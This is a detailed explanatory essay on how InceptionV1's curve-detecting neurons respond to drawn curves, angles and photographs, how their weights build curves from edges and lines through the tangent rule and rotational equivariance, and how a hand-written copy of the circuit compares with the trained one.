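An arc whose ends are 60 pixels apart turns through 180 degrees at radius 30, 60 degrees at radius 60, about 29 degrees at radius 120, and about 14 degrees at radius 240.

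The more tightly an arc curves, the more curve orientations it contains, from none in a straight line to all of them in a complete circle. If you rotate a tight arc by 20 degrees, another part of it takes on roughly the orientation that the neuron detects, so the neuron keeps firing. A nearly straight arc has no such part, so the same rotation removes most of the match.

The width of a neuron's orientation tuning therefore depends on the radius of the test curve. Two experimenters who used different radii would reach different conclusions about how selective the same neuron is.

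### Corners and straight edges

The triangle also makes it unclear whether curve detectors need a curve to respond. They respond to a wide range of radii, and even straight edges excite them somewhat within a narrow band of orientations, so they may respond to any shape that has an edge in the right place at the right angle.

"Curve Detectors" uses angles as a test case because nobody can draw every possible shape. An angle has two straight arms that meet at a corner, so it changes direction all at once instead of gradually. The paper varies the angles in much the same way as the curves and shows the results in the same kind of heatmap.

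The heatmap had two lines of activation rather than a filled triangle. Along each line, one arm of the angle matched the tangent of the neuron's preferred curve, meaning the curve's direction at that point. Responses were strongest where the lines touched, which is where the angle as a whole was most like the preferred curve.

A simplified example shows why this happens. In the arc of radius 60 that turns through 60 degrees, the left half tilts 15 degrees one way on average and the right half tilts 15 degrees the other way. The closest angle therefore has arms that also tilt by 15 degrees, with a turn of 30 degrees at the corner. If the corner is sharpened to a right angle, each arm tilts by 45 degrees and neither matches the arc. Rotating the drawing by 30 degrees one way makes the left arm match, and rotating it by 30 degrees the other way makes the right arm match. Between these two positions,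 neither arm matches. The two positions move further apart as the corner gets sharper, which produces two lines in the heatmap.

A fainter set of responses appeared to the right of these lines. They had the same cause, except that the arm inhibiting the neuron pointed outwards instead of inwards.

The group then drew a series of shapes that changed in stages from sharp angles to smooth curves. The strongest response increased at every stage, and the space between the heatmap's two lines gradually filled in to form the triangular shape that curves produce.

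The doubt was partly justified, since an edge in the right place does excite a curve detector. But one matching edge excites it less than two, and two straight arms excite it less than a smooth arc. The neuron is therefore selective for curves, though its preference is a matter of degree. A long curve consists of many short edges, each tilted slightly more than the last, so adding up edges with the right positions and tilts is one way of detecting it. "It detects curves" and "it adds up suitably arranged edges" are thus compatible descriptions. The neuron would fail as a curve detector only if it responded as strongly to a straight edge or a sharp corner as to an arc, which it does not.

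Angles are also the natural comparison for curves in biology, and *Clustered functional domains for curves and corners in cortical area V4* tested monkeys' responses to bars, curves and corners. But the series includes little about other alternatives, such as S-shapes or broken arcs, which share part of their outline with a plain curve.

The weak response to edges may also help explain the 45% of 3b:379's output that came from photographs without a labelled curve. Straight edges and corners are common in photographs, so many small responses to them could add up to a substantial share of that 45%. The group regarded these weak responses as a natural extension of curve detection, not a second function. That seems reasonable when judging the neuron's purity, but a weak signal from 3b:379 gives the next layer much less information about whether a curve is present than a strong one does.

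### Small changes with large effects

Within each triangle of the heatmaps, the response broke up into thin streaks, which the group called wisps. Two drawings that look nearly identical to a person could produce responses that differed by several standard deviations. The group concluded that curve detectors are "fragile and non-robust". They found the same problem in other families of neurons, starting with the edge-detecting Gabor filters in conv2d1.

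These jumps are large even compared with the strongest responses. A change of four standard deviations, for example, is a sixth of the maximum of 24. A neuron near its maximum would still fire strongly after a drop of that size, but one responding weakly to an imperfect curve could stop firing.

The group did not establish the cause. It may be the way convolutional networks reduce an image's resolution. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (2019) points out that most such networks shrink their grids without first blurring them, although blurring is the standard way to avoid distortion when reducing a signal's resolution. As a result, a small shift in the input can drastically change the output. InceptionV1 reduces its grid from 224 to 28 positions across by layer 3b, so neighbouring positions there are eight pixels apart. Rotating a 60-pixel arc by one degree about its middle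 moves each end by about half a pixel, and this could be enough to change which values the network keeps when it shrinks the grid.

*IRIS* (2026) takes precautions against a related problem when testing orientation tuning in vision transformers, which are newer networks that divide an image into square patches. It uses striped patterns instead of curves and limits how fine the stripes can be, so that the patches don't misrepresent them. It also shows each pattern at four offsets to reduce the influence of any one alignment.

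Superposition is another possible cause. Because features in superposition lie along directions that overlap slightly, activating one also activates others a little. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that attackers exploit these overlaps. The unwanted effect on feature j is

Σ a_i · ⟨f_i, f_j⟩

where a_i is the activation of another feature i, and ⟨f_i, f_j⟩ measures how much the two directions overlap. Suppose 50 features each have an activation of 0.1 and an overlap of 0.05 with feature j. If the overlaps have random signs, they mostly cancel and the total is typically about 0.035. If an attacker activates only features whose effects point the same way, the total is 0.25.

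Gorton and Lewis tested whether superposition makes networks easier to attack, using toy networks that represent 100 features with 20 units. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and training them to resist attacks reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, versions trained to resist attacks were easier for sparse autoencoders to reconstruct, which suggests that they also had less superposition. But the researchers could not directly change the amount of superposition in a real network, so they could not show that it makes real networks easier to attack.

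The resolution explanation fits the wisps better than this one does. Overlaps do the most damage when someone searches for the worst combination, but the group found the wisps without such a search, by varying orientation and curvature in regular steps. To test the resolution explanation, one could retrain InceptionV1 with blur added before each reduction in resolution and check whether the new curve detectors have smoother heatmaps. Varying only two properties revealed these jumps, so a search over every pixel would probably find worse ones, as the group acknowledged. They suggested studying attacks on single neurons in early layers, where researchers can trace the entire computation back to the image.

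Curve detectors are general in the sense that strong responses fill a broad region of the heatmap, which covers curves of many radii, colours and brightnesses. But they are also fragile, because within this region a neuron can respond quite differently to two nearly identical curves. The description "3b:379 responds to curves that face this way" therefore predicts the neuron's average behaviour over many drawings well, but not its exact response to any one of them.

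The same problem affects the tests of colour and fill. If a black curve and a red one produce different responses, the cause could be the colour or a tiny difference in how the renderer placed the line. A single pair of drawings is weak evidence, so a fair comparison needs whole heatmaps.

### The radial tuning curve

A heatmap shows one neuron's responses in detail, but ten heatmaps side by side are hard to compare. Cammarata suggested a more compact plot, the radial tuning curve, in which the angle around a circle represents orientation and the distance from the centre represents the strength of the response. A neuron that responds to one range of orientations appears as a single petal pointing in its preferred direction. Plotting the whole family together shows how well the neurons cover the circle, including any gaps. Some neurons in earlier layers also have a small second petal opposite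 the main one, which the group called an echo.

The plot has no axis for radius, so *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) combines radii by taking the maximum response. For each angle, it draws curves of several radii, finds the strongest response anywhere in each image, and plots the highest of these values.

Taking the maximum response across radii hides how much a neuron's response varies with radius. Suppose that, at one angle, one neuron responds with 8 to curves of ten different radii, while another responds with 8 at one radius and zero at the other nine. Their average responses are 8 and 0.8, but the plot shows both as 8. A neuron can therefore have a smooth petal on this plot even if its heatmap is full of wisps. The petal shows which orientations can excite the neuron, but little about how reliably they do so.

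Later researchers have reused both kinds of plot. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) repeated the drawn-curve test on the original neurons and on directions found by a sparse autoencoder. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) extended the radial plot to a group of directions that together represent orientation. Gorton also found that a widely available copy of InceptionV1 rescaled activations slightly differently from the original, which significantly changed the network's behaviour. Gorton corrected the copy before running the tests, so the results can be compared with those from 2020 on the same network.

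Interpreting even an accurate radial plot requires photographs. Neuron 4a:406, in the layer after 3b, appears on the plot to detect upward-facing curves, but it also responds, for no obvious reason, at two other angles. In photographs, it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle. The group concluded that it is better understood as a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions.

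## How edges and lines are assembled into a curve detector

The experiments with photographs and drawings recorded how the neuron responds to different images, but did not examine how it computes that response. The weights contain that information, and three of the seven arguments in *Zoom In* that curve detectors detect curves rely on them. *Zoom In* argues that a person can read a curve-detecting procedure from the weights leading into these neurons, that later neurons use the output as one would expect, and that someone who understands the procedure can write a copy by hand.

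The procedure runs through five layers. It needs several because neurons in the early layers receive input from small patches of the image, where large curves are almost straight. In conv2d2 the patch is at most 19 pixels wide, and across that distance an arc with a radius of 60 pixels bulges less than one pixel away from a straight line. In 3a the patch is up to 59 pixels wide, and the same arc bulges by nearly 8 pixels. The first three layers can therefore detect edges, lines and tight curves, but larger curves only start to look different from lines in 3a.

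### Edges in the first two layers

Each neuron in conv2d0 has a 7×7 grid of weights for every colour channel, so a researcher can display them as a small colour picture. Most of these pictures show either a Gabor filter or a colour-contrast detector. A Gabor filter has parallel light and dark stripes that fade towards the sides, and responds to an edge at the same angle as its stripes. A colour-contrast detector responds to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other.

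The filters are messier in InceptionV1 than in other networks. The OpenAI group thought the training signal probably hadn't reached the first layer well, because the network predates widespread use of batch normalization and the Adam optimizer, which made deep networks much easier to train.

A single Gabor filter is too specific to serve as a general edge detector. If an edge that is dark on the left produces a weighted sum of s, the same edge with the dark side on the right produces roughly −s, which ReLU turns into zero. The filter also misses edges at some positions. But Gabor filters almost always come in pairs with opposite weights, and adding the two responses removes the dependence on which side is dark:

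max(0, s) + max(0, −s) = |s|

Layer conv2d1 performs this kind of addition. It is a 1×1 convolution, so a single weight connects each of its neurons to each neuron in conv2d0. Some of its neurons, called complex Gabor units, resemble the complex cells in the biological visual system. A complex Gabor unit has positive weights from several Gabor filters at similar angles, including opposite pairs. It fires for an edge at its angle whichever side is darker, and it tolerates small changes in position. The tests with drawings showed that curve detectors are largely invariant to brightness, and part of that invariance is already present in conv2d1, before the network detects any curves.

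### Lines and tiny curves in conv2d2

Layer conv2d2 has a 3×3 convolution, so nine weights connect each pair of neurons, and what a neuron detects depends on their arrangement. A neuron detects lines if the complex Gabor units for one angle have positive weights along a row that runs in the same direction. Line detectors make up about a quarter of the layer's 192 neurons. If the angle changes slightly from one position to the next, the neuron detects a tiny curve made from a chain of short edges.

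The same edges can also form other shapes. In their article on equivariance, Olah and colleagues describe two neurons that combine edge detectors arranged around a central point. One has positive weights where the edges are perpendicular to a line from the centre, and detects a small circle. The other has positive weights where the edges run along that line, and detects lines that spread outwards.

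Colour-contrast detectors also excite a line detector if their colour boundary runs along the line, and inhibit it if the boundary crosses the line. The line detector therefore responds more strongly when the colours on its two sides differ, whatever those colours are. This probably explains much of why the curve detectors in 3b, which the network builds partly from lines, respond more strongly when the colour changes at the boundary.

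Two families of neurons in conv2d2 already count as curve detectors. Concentric-curve neurons respond to several small curves with the same orientation and increasing radii, like part of a ripple. *Curve Detectors* suggests that these neurons help later curve detectors respond to a wide range of radii, but it does not test this. Combed-edge neurons respond to a line with several shorter lines sticking out of it at right angles. The shorter lines also make the neurons respond to curves, and later layers use these neurons to build larger curve detectors.

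These neurons are still only loosely selective. Line detectors, for example, respond moderately to a small curve tangent to their preferred line. The curve neurons also have echoes, the weak second responses about 180 degrees from their preferred orientation.

### Early curves in 3a

The early curve detectors in 3a take their input from line and small-curve detectors in conv2d2. A line detector excites an early curve detector at the positions where its line would be tangent to the curve, touching it and running in the same direction. The resulting detector responds to a single, larger curve and no longer needs a set of concentric ones.

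The early curve detectors resemble those in 3b in many ways, but they still have echoes. They are also outside their layer's 5×5 branch, which specializes in colour. The network therefore has to bring their output into the 5×5 branch of 3b, and the weights become hard to read at this step.

### Reading weights through a bottleneck

As described earlier, the group multiplied the weights on either side of the 32 intermediate channels to get a single weight for each connection:

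W(k, i, p) = Σ_j W5(k, j, p) · W1(j, i)

Here i is a neuron in 3a, k is a curve detector in 3b, and j runs over the 32 intermediate channels. W1 contains the weights of the 1×1 convolution, W5 contains those of the 5×5 convolution, and p is one of the 25 offsets in the 5×5 window.

Ignoring the ReLU in the intermediate channels can give the wrong value for a neuron's effect on the curve detector. Suppose neuron i feeds two channels with weights 0.5 and −0.2, and at one position these channels feed the curve detector with weights 2 and 1. The multiplied weight is 0.5 · 2 − 0.2 · 1 = 0.8. But if neuron i has an activation of 1 and nothing else feeds the channels, ReLU turns the second channel's −0.2 into zero, and the real effect is 1.0.

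*Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021), the Circuits article on this method, calls the products expanded weights. It recommends skipping bottlenecks because they squeeze so much information into a few channels that the channels are often polysemantic. Neurons in 3a are easier to name than these channels. The article labels each neuron in its diagrams with its feature visualization, much as someone reverse-engineering a program would give its variables meaningful names.

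Expanded weights can also hide a strong connection. Neuron 3b:345 detects boundaries between fine and coarse detail, whichever side has the fine detail. It combines neurons in 3a that respond to fine detail on one side with others that respond to it on the other. If you expand the weights one layer further back, a conv2d2 neuron for fine detail has positive weights through one route and negative weights through the other. These cancel, so the conv2d2 neuron appears to have almost no effect on 3b:345, although it strongly affects the 3a neurons in between.

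The same thing would happen in the early layers of the curve circuit. A complex Gabor unit adds the responses of two filters with opposite weights, w and −w. If you ignored the ReLU and expanded the unit's weights back to the pixels, they would sum to zero, and the unit would appear not to respond to edges. Reading the circuit one layer at a time is therefore safer. The step from 3a to 3b is relatively safe because it crosses only the bottleneck's ReLU and no max pooling.

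### The tangent rule

*Zoom In* begins with the simplest case, an early curve detector and a curve detector in 3b with the same orientation. The expanded weights between them form a curve of strong positive values, surrounded by zero or slightly negative values. At each point along the large curve, the early detector responds to a smaller curve tangent to it, and the 3b detector adds up these responses through the positive weights.

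An early detector with the opposite orientation has negative weights along the same curve. Olah and colleagues found that, for every pair of early and later curve detectors, the early detector excites the later one at every point along the curve if their orientations are similar and inhibits it if they are opposed.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works. The neuron detects an arch, which rises on the left, is level at the top and falls on the right. It receives input from three line detectors, for rising, level and falling lines, at three positions:

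| Position | Weight from rising line | Weight from level line | Weight from falling line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| Middle | −1 | +2 | −1 |
| Right | −2 | 0 | +2 |

Each detector outputs 1 where it finds its line and 0 elsewhere, and the neuron has a bias of −1. Three test shapes then give these totals:

- **Matching arch (rising, level, falling):** 2 + 2 + 2 − 1 = 5.
- **Level straight line:** 0 + 2 + 0 − 1 = 1.
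- **Reversed curve (falling, level, rising):** −2 + 2 − 2 − 1 = −3, which ReLU turns into zero.

The strength of the real neurons' responses to these three kinds of shape follows the same order. The weak response to the straight line comes from the same weights that detect the arch, so the neuron does not need a second function to produce it.

Early curve detectors are useful because they can distinguish an arch from its reverse. In the example, a level line is tangent to both curves at the middle position, so the line detector adds 2 in either case. If we replace that detector with an early arch detector (weight +2) and an early detector for the reversed curve (weight −2), the total for the arch is still 5, but the total for the reversed curve drops to −7.

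With the original line detectors but no negative weights, the reversed curve would produce 0 + 2 + 0 − 1 = 1. The neuron would then have a weak second response 180 degrees from its preferred orientation, like the echoes in conv2d2 and 3a.

The curve detectors in 3b have no visible echoes, even though their inputs do. Inhibition from early curve detectors with the opposite orientation would be enough to remove them. Suppose an early detector produces 10 for its preferred curve and an echo of 2 for the reversed curve, while the opposite detector produces 2 and 10. If their weights are +1 and −1, the preferred curve gives 10 − 2 = 8 and the reversed curve gives 2 − 10 = −8, which ReLU sets to zero. This doesn't explain why the echoes form, which later work attributes to a continuous code for orientation.

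The real weights have finer structure than the example. When an early detector's orientation differs slightly from the later one's, its weights are often stronger towards one end of the curve. This makes sense because the curve's direction changes across the window. Positions in 3a are eight pixels apart, so the outermost centres in a row of five are 32 pixels apart. Over that distance, an arc with a radius of 60 pixels turns about 31 degrees. An early detector tilted 15 degrees from the later one therefore matches one end of the arc better than the middle.

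The weights also provide evidence that the neuron responds only to curves. A search through photographs can miss a rare stimulus, but any other pattern that strongly excited the neuron should have to act through large weights that don't fit the curve. Olah and colleagues saw no such weights, although they acknowledged that they did not understand the role of many smaller ones.

### The same weights, rotated

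A curve detector facing up and one facing right have nearly the same circuit, turned by 90 degrees. Rotating the image therefore moves the response from one neuron to another, as the experiments with rotated photographs showed, because the weights rotate too. If T is a rotation that carries each neuron to its counterpart and each position in the window to its rotated position, the weights approximately satisfy

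W(k, i, p) = W(T(k), T(i), T(p))

The weight between two neurons depends on the angle between their orientations and on where the input lies relative to the curve, but not on their absolute orientations.

Olah and colleagues illustrated this with four early curve detectors and four later ones, each set spaced 90 degrees apart, which gives 16 pictures of weights, one for each pair. The four pictures for pairs with matching orientations show excitation, and the others show mostly inhibition. From one later detector to the next, the inputs shift by one place and the pictures rotate by a quarter turn.

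The group chose these neurons for their clean weights and even spacing, so they are a favourable example. Rotations of 90 degrees also suit the architecture because they map a square grid exactly onto itself. The full family has ten members, and the angles between most of them do not line up with the grid, so their weights can only be approximate copies of one another.

A convolutional layer uses the same weights at every position, so shifting the image shifts the responses (apart from effects such as pooling). InceptionV1 has no similar constraint for rotation, so the network must have learned the rotational symmetry in its weights from photographs. This symmetry suggests that the ten neurons perform the same computation in ten orientations, because unrelated texture detectors that happened to respond to curves would not be expected to share a rotated wiring pattern.

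Equivariance also makes the circuit much easier to study. Suppose there were ten early and ten later curve detectors, each set evenly spaced in orientation. Their connections would form 100 pictures of weights, but only ten would be different, one for each angle between an early detector and a later one. The other 90 would be rotated copies. Families of edge and line detectors also repeat in this way. Across the whole curve circuit, equivariance reduces what has to be understood by an estimated factor of 50, from around 50,000 weights to the equivalent of roughly 1,000.

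Olah and colleagues compare this to finding the same function copied throughout a computer program. Once you recognize the copies, you only need to understand the function once. But finding the copies took a lot of manual work, and each one still has to be checked, because a neuron with slightly different wiring could have an exception that the common description misses.

As a check, the researchers trained another network in which they forced half of the neurons to come in sets of 16 rotated copies. They did not try to tune it, and its accuracy was very poor. Even so, at the level of 3b it learned counterparts to several of InceptionV1's families, including curve detectors, boundary detectors and neurons that respond to the parting of fur. The researchers had predicted this, so it is some evidence that they correctly identified the families as rotated copies. It is weaker evidence about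 whether any particular weight in InceptionV1 has the role they gave it.

### Combing

The tangent rule does not account for combing, the extra excitation from short perpendicular lines that appeared in the feature visualizations. The lines can be on either the inner or outer side of the curve, and the combed-edge neurons in conv2d2 contribute to the effect. *Curve Detectors* discusses four possible explanations without favouring any.

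The simplest explanation is that many important curves in photographs have lines running into them, such as the spokes of a wheel or the marks around the rim of a clock. A detector that responds a little more when such lines are present would then be slightly better at finding the curves that matter for classification.

The network may also use curve detectors to help detect fur. Strands of fur often stick out from an animal's outline, and a large share of ImageNet's categories are animals.

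Combing might also be a form of contrast. Curves with the opposite orientation strongly inhibit a curve detector, so it may respond best when the direction of lines changes sharply between the curve and its surroundings. Perpendicular lines differ most from the curve's direction, while a plain background has no lines to provide this contrast.

The remaining explanation is that combing is a side effect of how the network builds the detectors. A line or curve detector has to distinguish a single strong line from a repeating texture, such as parallel stripes. It seems to do this partly through weak inhibition from parallel lines beside the curve. The network could produce this inhibition indirectly, by having a neuron for perpendicular lines excite the detector and having parallel lines inhibit that neuron. Perpendicular lines in conv2d0 do inhibit edge detectors in conv2d1, so the necessary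 wiring exists.

An indirect connection of this kind limits the inhibition. Suppose the perpendicular-line neuron adds 3 to the curve detector's total. Parallel lines can silence that neuron and remove the 3, but they cannot reduce the total any further, because ReLU keeps the neuron's activation from going negative. A direct negative weight has no such limit. The network also doesn't need a special set of neurons to supply the limited inhibition. The drawback is that a real perpendicular line makes the curve detector fire more.

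Combing also occurs in line detectors and in nearly every other shape detector built from lines. This fits the construction explanation best, since spokes and clock marks would explain combing in curve detectors specifically. The group also found combing in networks trained on Places365, a dataset of scene photographs, which weakens the explanation that combing comes from the many animals in ImageNet. Neither observation is decisive, because scenes also contain wheels and animals, and straight objects such as fences and rulers also have perpendicular lines. The same article mentions weak evidence of combing in the brain of a macaque monkey, where one of the stimuli that most excited a neuron was a circular shape with protruding lines.

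One could test the construction explanation by removing the excitation from perpendicular-line neurons and showing the curve detector a plain curve, with no lines running into it. If the explanation is right, the detector's response should fall, because those neurons must be partly active even for a plain curve. Otherwise, parallel lines would have no excitation to remove. If combing only reflects the spokes and marks found in photographs, the response should barely change.

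### Why the circuit is concentrated in one branch

All 30 curve-related neurons in 3b are in its 5×5 branch, possibly because of the branch's bottleneck. The branch's 96 neurons can only receive information that passes through its 32 intermediate channels, so it is efficient to group neurons that need similar information, because they can share these channels. The branch also has a disproportionate number of neurons for boundaries, eyes and fur, many of which use some of the same inputs as the curve detectors.

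*Branch Specialization* proposes that training reinforces this arrangement. If the intermediate channels happen to carry curve information early in training, the neurons after them can more easily become curve detectors. Those neurons then make it more useful for the channels to carry curve information. The article presents this as an intuition and does not demonstrate it step by step, but it would explain why such a strong grouping developed without anyone designing it.

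Curve detection is less concentrated in the 5×5 branch of 3b when directions in the layer are considered as well as single neurons. Gorton first trained a sparse autoencoder on only that branch, assuming that each feature would be confined to the branch with the most suitable window size. Later experiments on the whole layer showed that features spread across branches more than expected. Curve features were among the most concentrated in the 5×5 branch, but even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weighting there.

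The two findings are compatible because a neuron in another branch can carry a little information about curves without looking like a curve detector. But they mean that the circuit for the ten neurons is only part of how the layer represents curves. Some of the rest is in neurons with different windows and bottlenecks, which the pictures of curve weights don't show.

Some evidence also suggests that the specialization continues in later layers. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) traces connections by removing a feature and finding what changes most in the next layer. In one example, the 5×5 branches of successive layers seem to form a connected circuit, ending in features for fluffy white fur and dogs' legs. This single example is far from the curve detectors, so it doesn't show that curve information stays in these branches.

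### What the next layer builds from curves

Feature visualizations alone can give the wrong idea of what a neuron does for the network. Looking at how the next layer uses the neuron is a separate check on its interpretation. For example, the visualizations of triangle detectors in 3a show triangles, but later neurons often use these detectors simply to detect several edges at once, or combine them with other neurons to detect convex boundaries.

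Curve detectors do much better on this check. Layer 4a combines them into detectors for large circles, spirals, boundaries and three-dimensional shapes. In a circle detector, the weights for each curve detector are positioned where its arc belongs on the circumference, with the arch at the top, the reversed arch at the bottom and the others around the sides. The circle detector responds to a circle in any rotation because a rotated circle has the same arcs in the same places.

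Swapping the curve detectors with their opposites produces what the group calls an evolute, a shape made of curves that face away from the middle. The reversed arch is at the top and the arch is at the bottom.

Olah and colleagues found the same arrangement at several scales. Tiny curves in conv2d2 form small circles in 3a, early curves in 3a form medium-sized evolutes in 3b, and the full curve detectors form large circles and evolutes in 4a. A neuron that mainly responded to clocks would be poorly suited to detecting one particular side of a circle, so these weights support the view that the network uses the curve detectors' output as information about curves.

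This evidence is qualitative. The researchers chose clear examples and had not classified all the neurons in 4a, so they could not say what share of the curve detectors' influence goes to such shapes. They believed the 5×5 branch of 4a specializes in complex shapes and three-dimensional geometry, but they had no count like the one for 3b.

Neurons also become harder to name in 4a. For example, 4a:406 looked like a curve detector but turned out to respond to the tops of cups and pans. A circle seen at an angle is an ellipse, which has tight curves at both ends and broad curves between them, so it is less surprising that several kinds of arc excite the neuron.

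*Curve Detectors* uses 4a:406 as an example of how interpretation can be subjective. People usually treat a curve as an abstract shape and a coffee cup as an object. Most layers of the network separate the two in a similar way, but 4a is where shapes turn into objects, so the interpreter has to choose which description to use.

Two tests could show which description best predicts the neuron's response. If it detects tilted circles, drawings of flattened ellipses should excite it more than single arcs. If it detects cups, real cups should excite it more than equally good ellipses. But a neuron could respond partly to all three, and then no single label would be right, even if the weights were perfectly clear.

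### The many small weights

The clear pictures of curve weights come from the strongest connections. Each curve detector has 6,400 expanded weights from 3a, most of them in connections that nobody has explained. *Visualizing Weights* says its researchers usually looked at the largest weights, and that examining the long tail of small ones soon became impractical. They did not know how much of the computation the small weights contained.

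Whether the small weights matter depends on how they are organized. Suppose that 100 of the weights are 0.5, the other 6,300 have a size of 0.02, and every input has an activation of 1. The large weights add 50 to the neuron's total. If the small weights have random signs, they mostly cancel and typically change the total by about 1.6. If they all have the same sign, they change it by 126, more than twice as much as the large weights do. A picture that shows only the largest weights would look the same in both cases.

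Some of the small weights may be by-products of the bottleneck. The 6,400 expanded weights of one curve detector come from 800 weights of its own and 8,192 that it shares with the rest of the branch. Because 96 neurons share the same 32 channels, a channel that is useful for detecting a curve may also carry information irrelevant to the curve. The neuron's weights from other channels can partly cancel this information, which would probably leave small residual weights.

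The small weights could also have a real function. They might help the neuron ignore colour and texture, since the group found that shape detectors incorporate increasingly sophisticated information about both from layer to layer. They might also contribute to the fragile responses seen as wisps in the heatmaps. Polysemantic neurons in 3a are a particular concern, because even a small weight from one could carry information about several unrelated things. A faint second function of the curve detector, spread over hundreds of these connections, would be almost impossible to see in the weights.

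*Visualizing Weights* suggests two ways around the problem, both with drawbacks. Researchers could train sparse networks, which have fewer small weights, but the results might not apply to ordinary networks. They could also summarize all of a neuron's weights as a few typical patterns. This works well for some families, but the patterns can themselves be polysemantic. Each neuron also gets its own set, which makes it harder to see how the whole network fits together.

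A more direct approach is to remove the small weights and see how the neuron's responses change. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) is part of a line of research on finding the parts of a network needed to preserve a given feature. It credits the Circuits articles with "strong visual intuition" for how simple features combine into complex ones. Pruning could supplement that intuition with measurements. If 3b:379 kept nearly the same responses to photographs with only its line and early curve inputs connected, the tangent rule would explain most of its behaviour. If its strong responses survived but its weak ones changed, the small weights would be a likely source of the 45% of its output that came from photographs without a labelled curve.

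## The curve circuit written by hand

If the tangent rule explains how InceptionV1 detects curves, someone who understands it should be able to write a working curve detector without any training. Chris Olah tried this by writing a short Python program that filled in the weights of a blank neural network. The weights build up to a family of curve detectors over five layers and hundreds of neurons. Nick Cammarata then expanded the network for *Curve Circuits*, which calls it an "artificial artificial neural network".

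Olah set the new weights without looking at InceptionV1's. Olah and colleagues call the result a cleanroom reimplementation, a term from software engineering. In a strict clean room, one team studies an existing program and describes what it does, and a second team that has never seen the code writes a new program from the description. The term fits only loosely here because Olah had also worked out the earliest explanations of how the trained curve neurons use lines and edges. The exercise therefore doesn't show that someone unfamiliar with the circuit could have rebuilt it from the written description alone.

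The circuit has about 50,000 parameters. In a 2021 80,000 Hours interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah said the largest circuit the group had carefully understood was probably about this size. Rewriting neurons by hand is a stricter standard than recognizing what they detect. In his 2020 talk, Olah estimated the group understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, but the hand-written network covers only hundreds.

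### The recipe

The steps below follow the group's description of the circuit. The formulas are one simple way to carry out each step, and Olah's program may have used others.

1. Choose the orientations for each family, such as every 36 degrees around the full circle for ten curve detectors, and a set of angles across 180 degrees for edges and lines.

2. Write the Gabor filters for the first layer. For an edge at angle α, the weight at pixel (x, y) is

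   w(x, y) = exp(−(x² + y²) / 2σ²) · sin(2πu / λ)

   where u = y · cos α − x · sin α is the distance from a line at angle α through the centre. The constant σ sets the size of the filter and λ the width of its stripes. Add a second filter with every weight reversed.

3. In the next layer, give each pair of opposite filters equal positive weights to one neuron. This neuron responds to an edge whichever side is darker.

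4. Build lines by placing positive weights from these edge neurons along a row that runs in the same direction as the edge. Build small curves by changing the angle slightly from one position to the next.

5. Build larger curves along an arc of radius r. At each position p in the window, calculate the distance d from the arc, the direction t in which the arc runs and the orientation θ in which it faces. Then set the weights:

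   from a line detector at angle α: A · exp(−d² / 2s²) · cos(2(α − t))

   from an early curve detector with orientation β: B · exp(−d² / 2s²) · cos(β − θ)

6. Set each neuron's bias low enough that a partial match leaves it silent.

7. Rotate the arc to the next orientation and recalculate, until the family is complete.

The cosines in step 5 provide the tangent rule's excitation and inhibition. Each equals 1 for an input that matches the arc, and −1 for a line at right angles to the arc or a curve facing the opposite way. The factor of 2 appears only in the line formula because a line looks the same after a rotation of 180 degrees, while a curve has to rotate 360. The exponential reduces the weights towards zero with distance from the arc, and the constant s sets how quickly.

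A short program can fill in this large circuit because the rule generates many weights from a few choices. With ten early curve detectors, ten later ones and 25 positions in the window, the second formula in step 5 sets 2,500 weights from the three constants B, s and r.

The formula also reproduces, without a separate rule, the uneven weights of early curve detectors tilted slightly relative to the later one. For a tilt of 15 degrees and an arc radius of 60 pixels, the weight is about B at one end of a five-position window, 0.97B in the middle and 0.87B at the other end.

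However, the formula would not reproduce combing, because it gives a negative weight to perpendicular lines along the arc. Reproducing it would require another rule, and the group had no settled explanation of combing on which to base one.

### How closely the copy matches

The group showed both sets of curve detectors the same drawn curves, which varied in radius and orientation, and compared their responses. *Curve Circuits* concludes that the artificial neurons "approximate the natural ones" across a range of both properties. In 2020, *Zoom In* had already described the hand-written weights as significantly mimicking the originals.

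These are qualitative judgements. A correlation between the two sets of responses would be more informative, although it could be well below 1 even for a very good copy. The trained neurons' responses to nearly identical drawings can differ by several standard deviations, and the described algorithm doesn't predict these jumps. If 80% of the variance in each network's responses came from a smooth pattern that both share, and the other 20% from unrelated jumps, the correlation would be only 0.8, even though the copy had captured the smooth pattern perfectly.

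The hand-written network could also help decide whether the jumps in InceptionV1's responses come from superposition or from the way InceptionV1 reduces the image's resolution. It was written without unrelated features, so if it reduces resolution in the same way and its responses are equally jumpy, superposition is not needed to explain the jumps.

The hand-written neurons might have responded as strongly to nearly straight lines as to curves, or preferred the wrong radius. Either result would have shown that the group's description was missing something important. The match is weaker evidence if the researchers adjusted constants such as r and the biases until the responses looked right, since some of the agreement would then come from fitting. But a few constants shared by a whole family leave much less room for fitting than thousands of separate weights do.

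### What the copy leaves out

Unlike the trained detectors, the hand-written ones are not robust to changes in colour and texture. The recipe lacks the connections that give InceptionV1's shape neurons information about colour and texture, such as those from colour-contrast detectors to line detectors in conv2d2.

This omission would matter much more in photographs than in drawings of a plain curve on a plain background, which have no texture to trigger false responses. In a photograph of fur or grass, short edges point in many directions, and some will happen to lie along the arc. A detector that only adds up suitable edges can fire for them even without a continuous curve. The trained network may have learned to suppress such responses, but a comparison on plain drawings would not show this.

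The copy also leaves out the thousands of small weights that nobody had explained. Its success on drawn curves shows that a network can be selective for orientation and radius without them. InceptionV1's own curve detectors might not stay selective if someone removed their small weights, because training adjusted the large and small weights together.

Testing the handwritten copy on photographs could show more about what the small weights do. About 45% of the output of 3b:379 came from images in which Cammarata had found no suitable curve. If the copy responded to the same images, the likely cause would be faint curves or edges that happened to line up, and the tangent rule would explain responses to both. If the copy did not respond, something else in the trained weights would have to be causing the original neuron's response. Extra responses from the copy would be harder to interpret, because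 it has no way to suppress responses to texture.

### Whether anyone put the copy into InceptionV1

A more demanding test would replace InceptionV1's curve detectors with the hand-written ones and measure how well the network still classified photographs. No one seems to have published accuracy figures from such a test.
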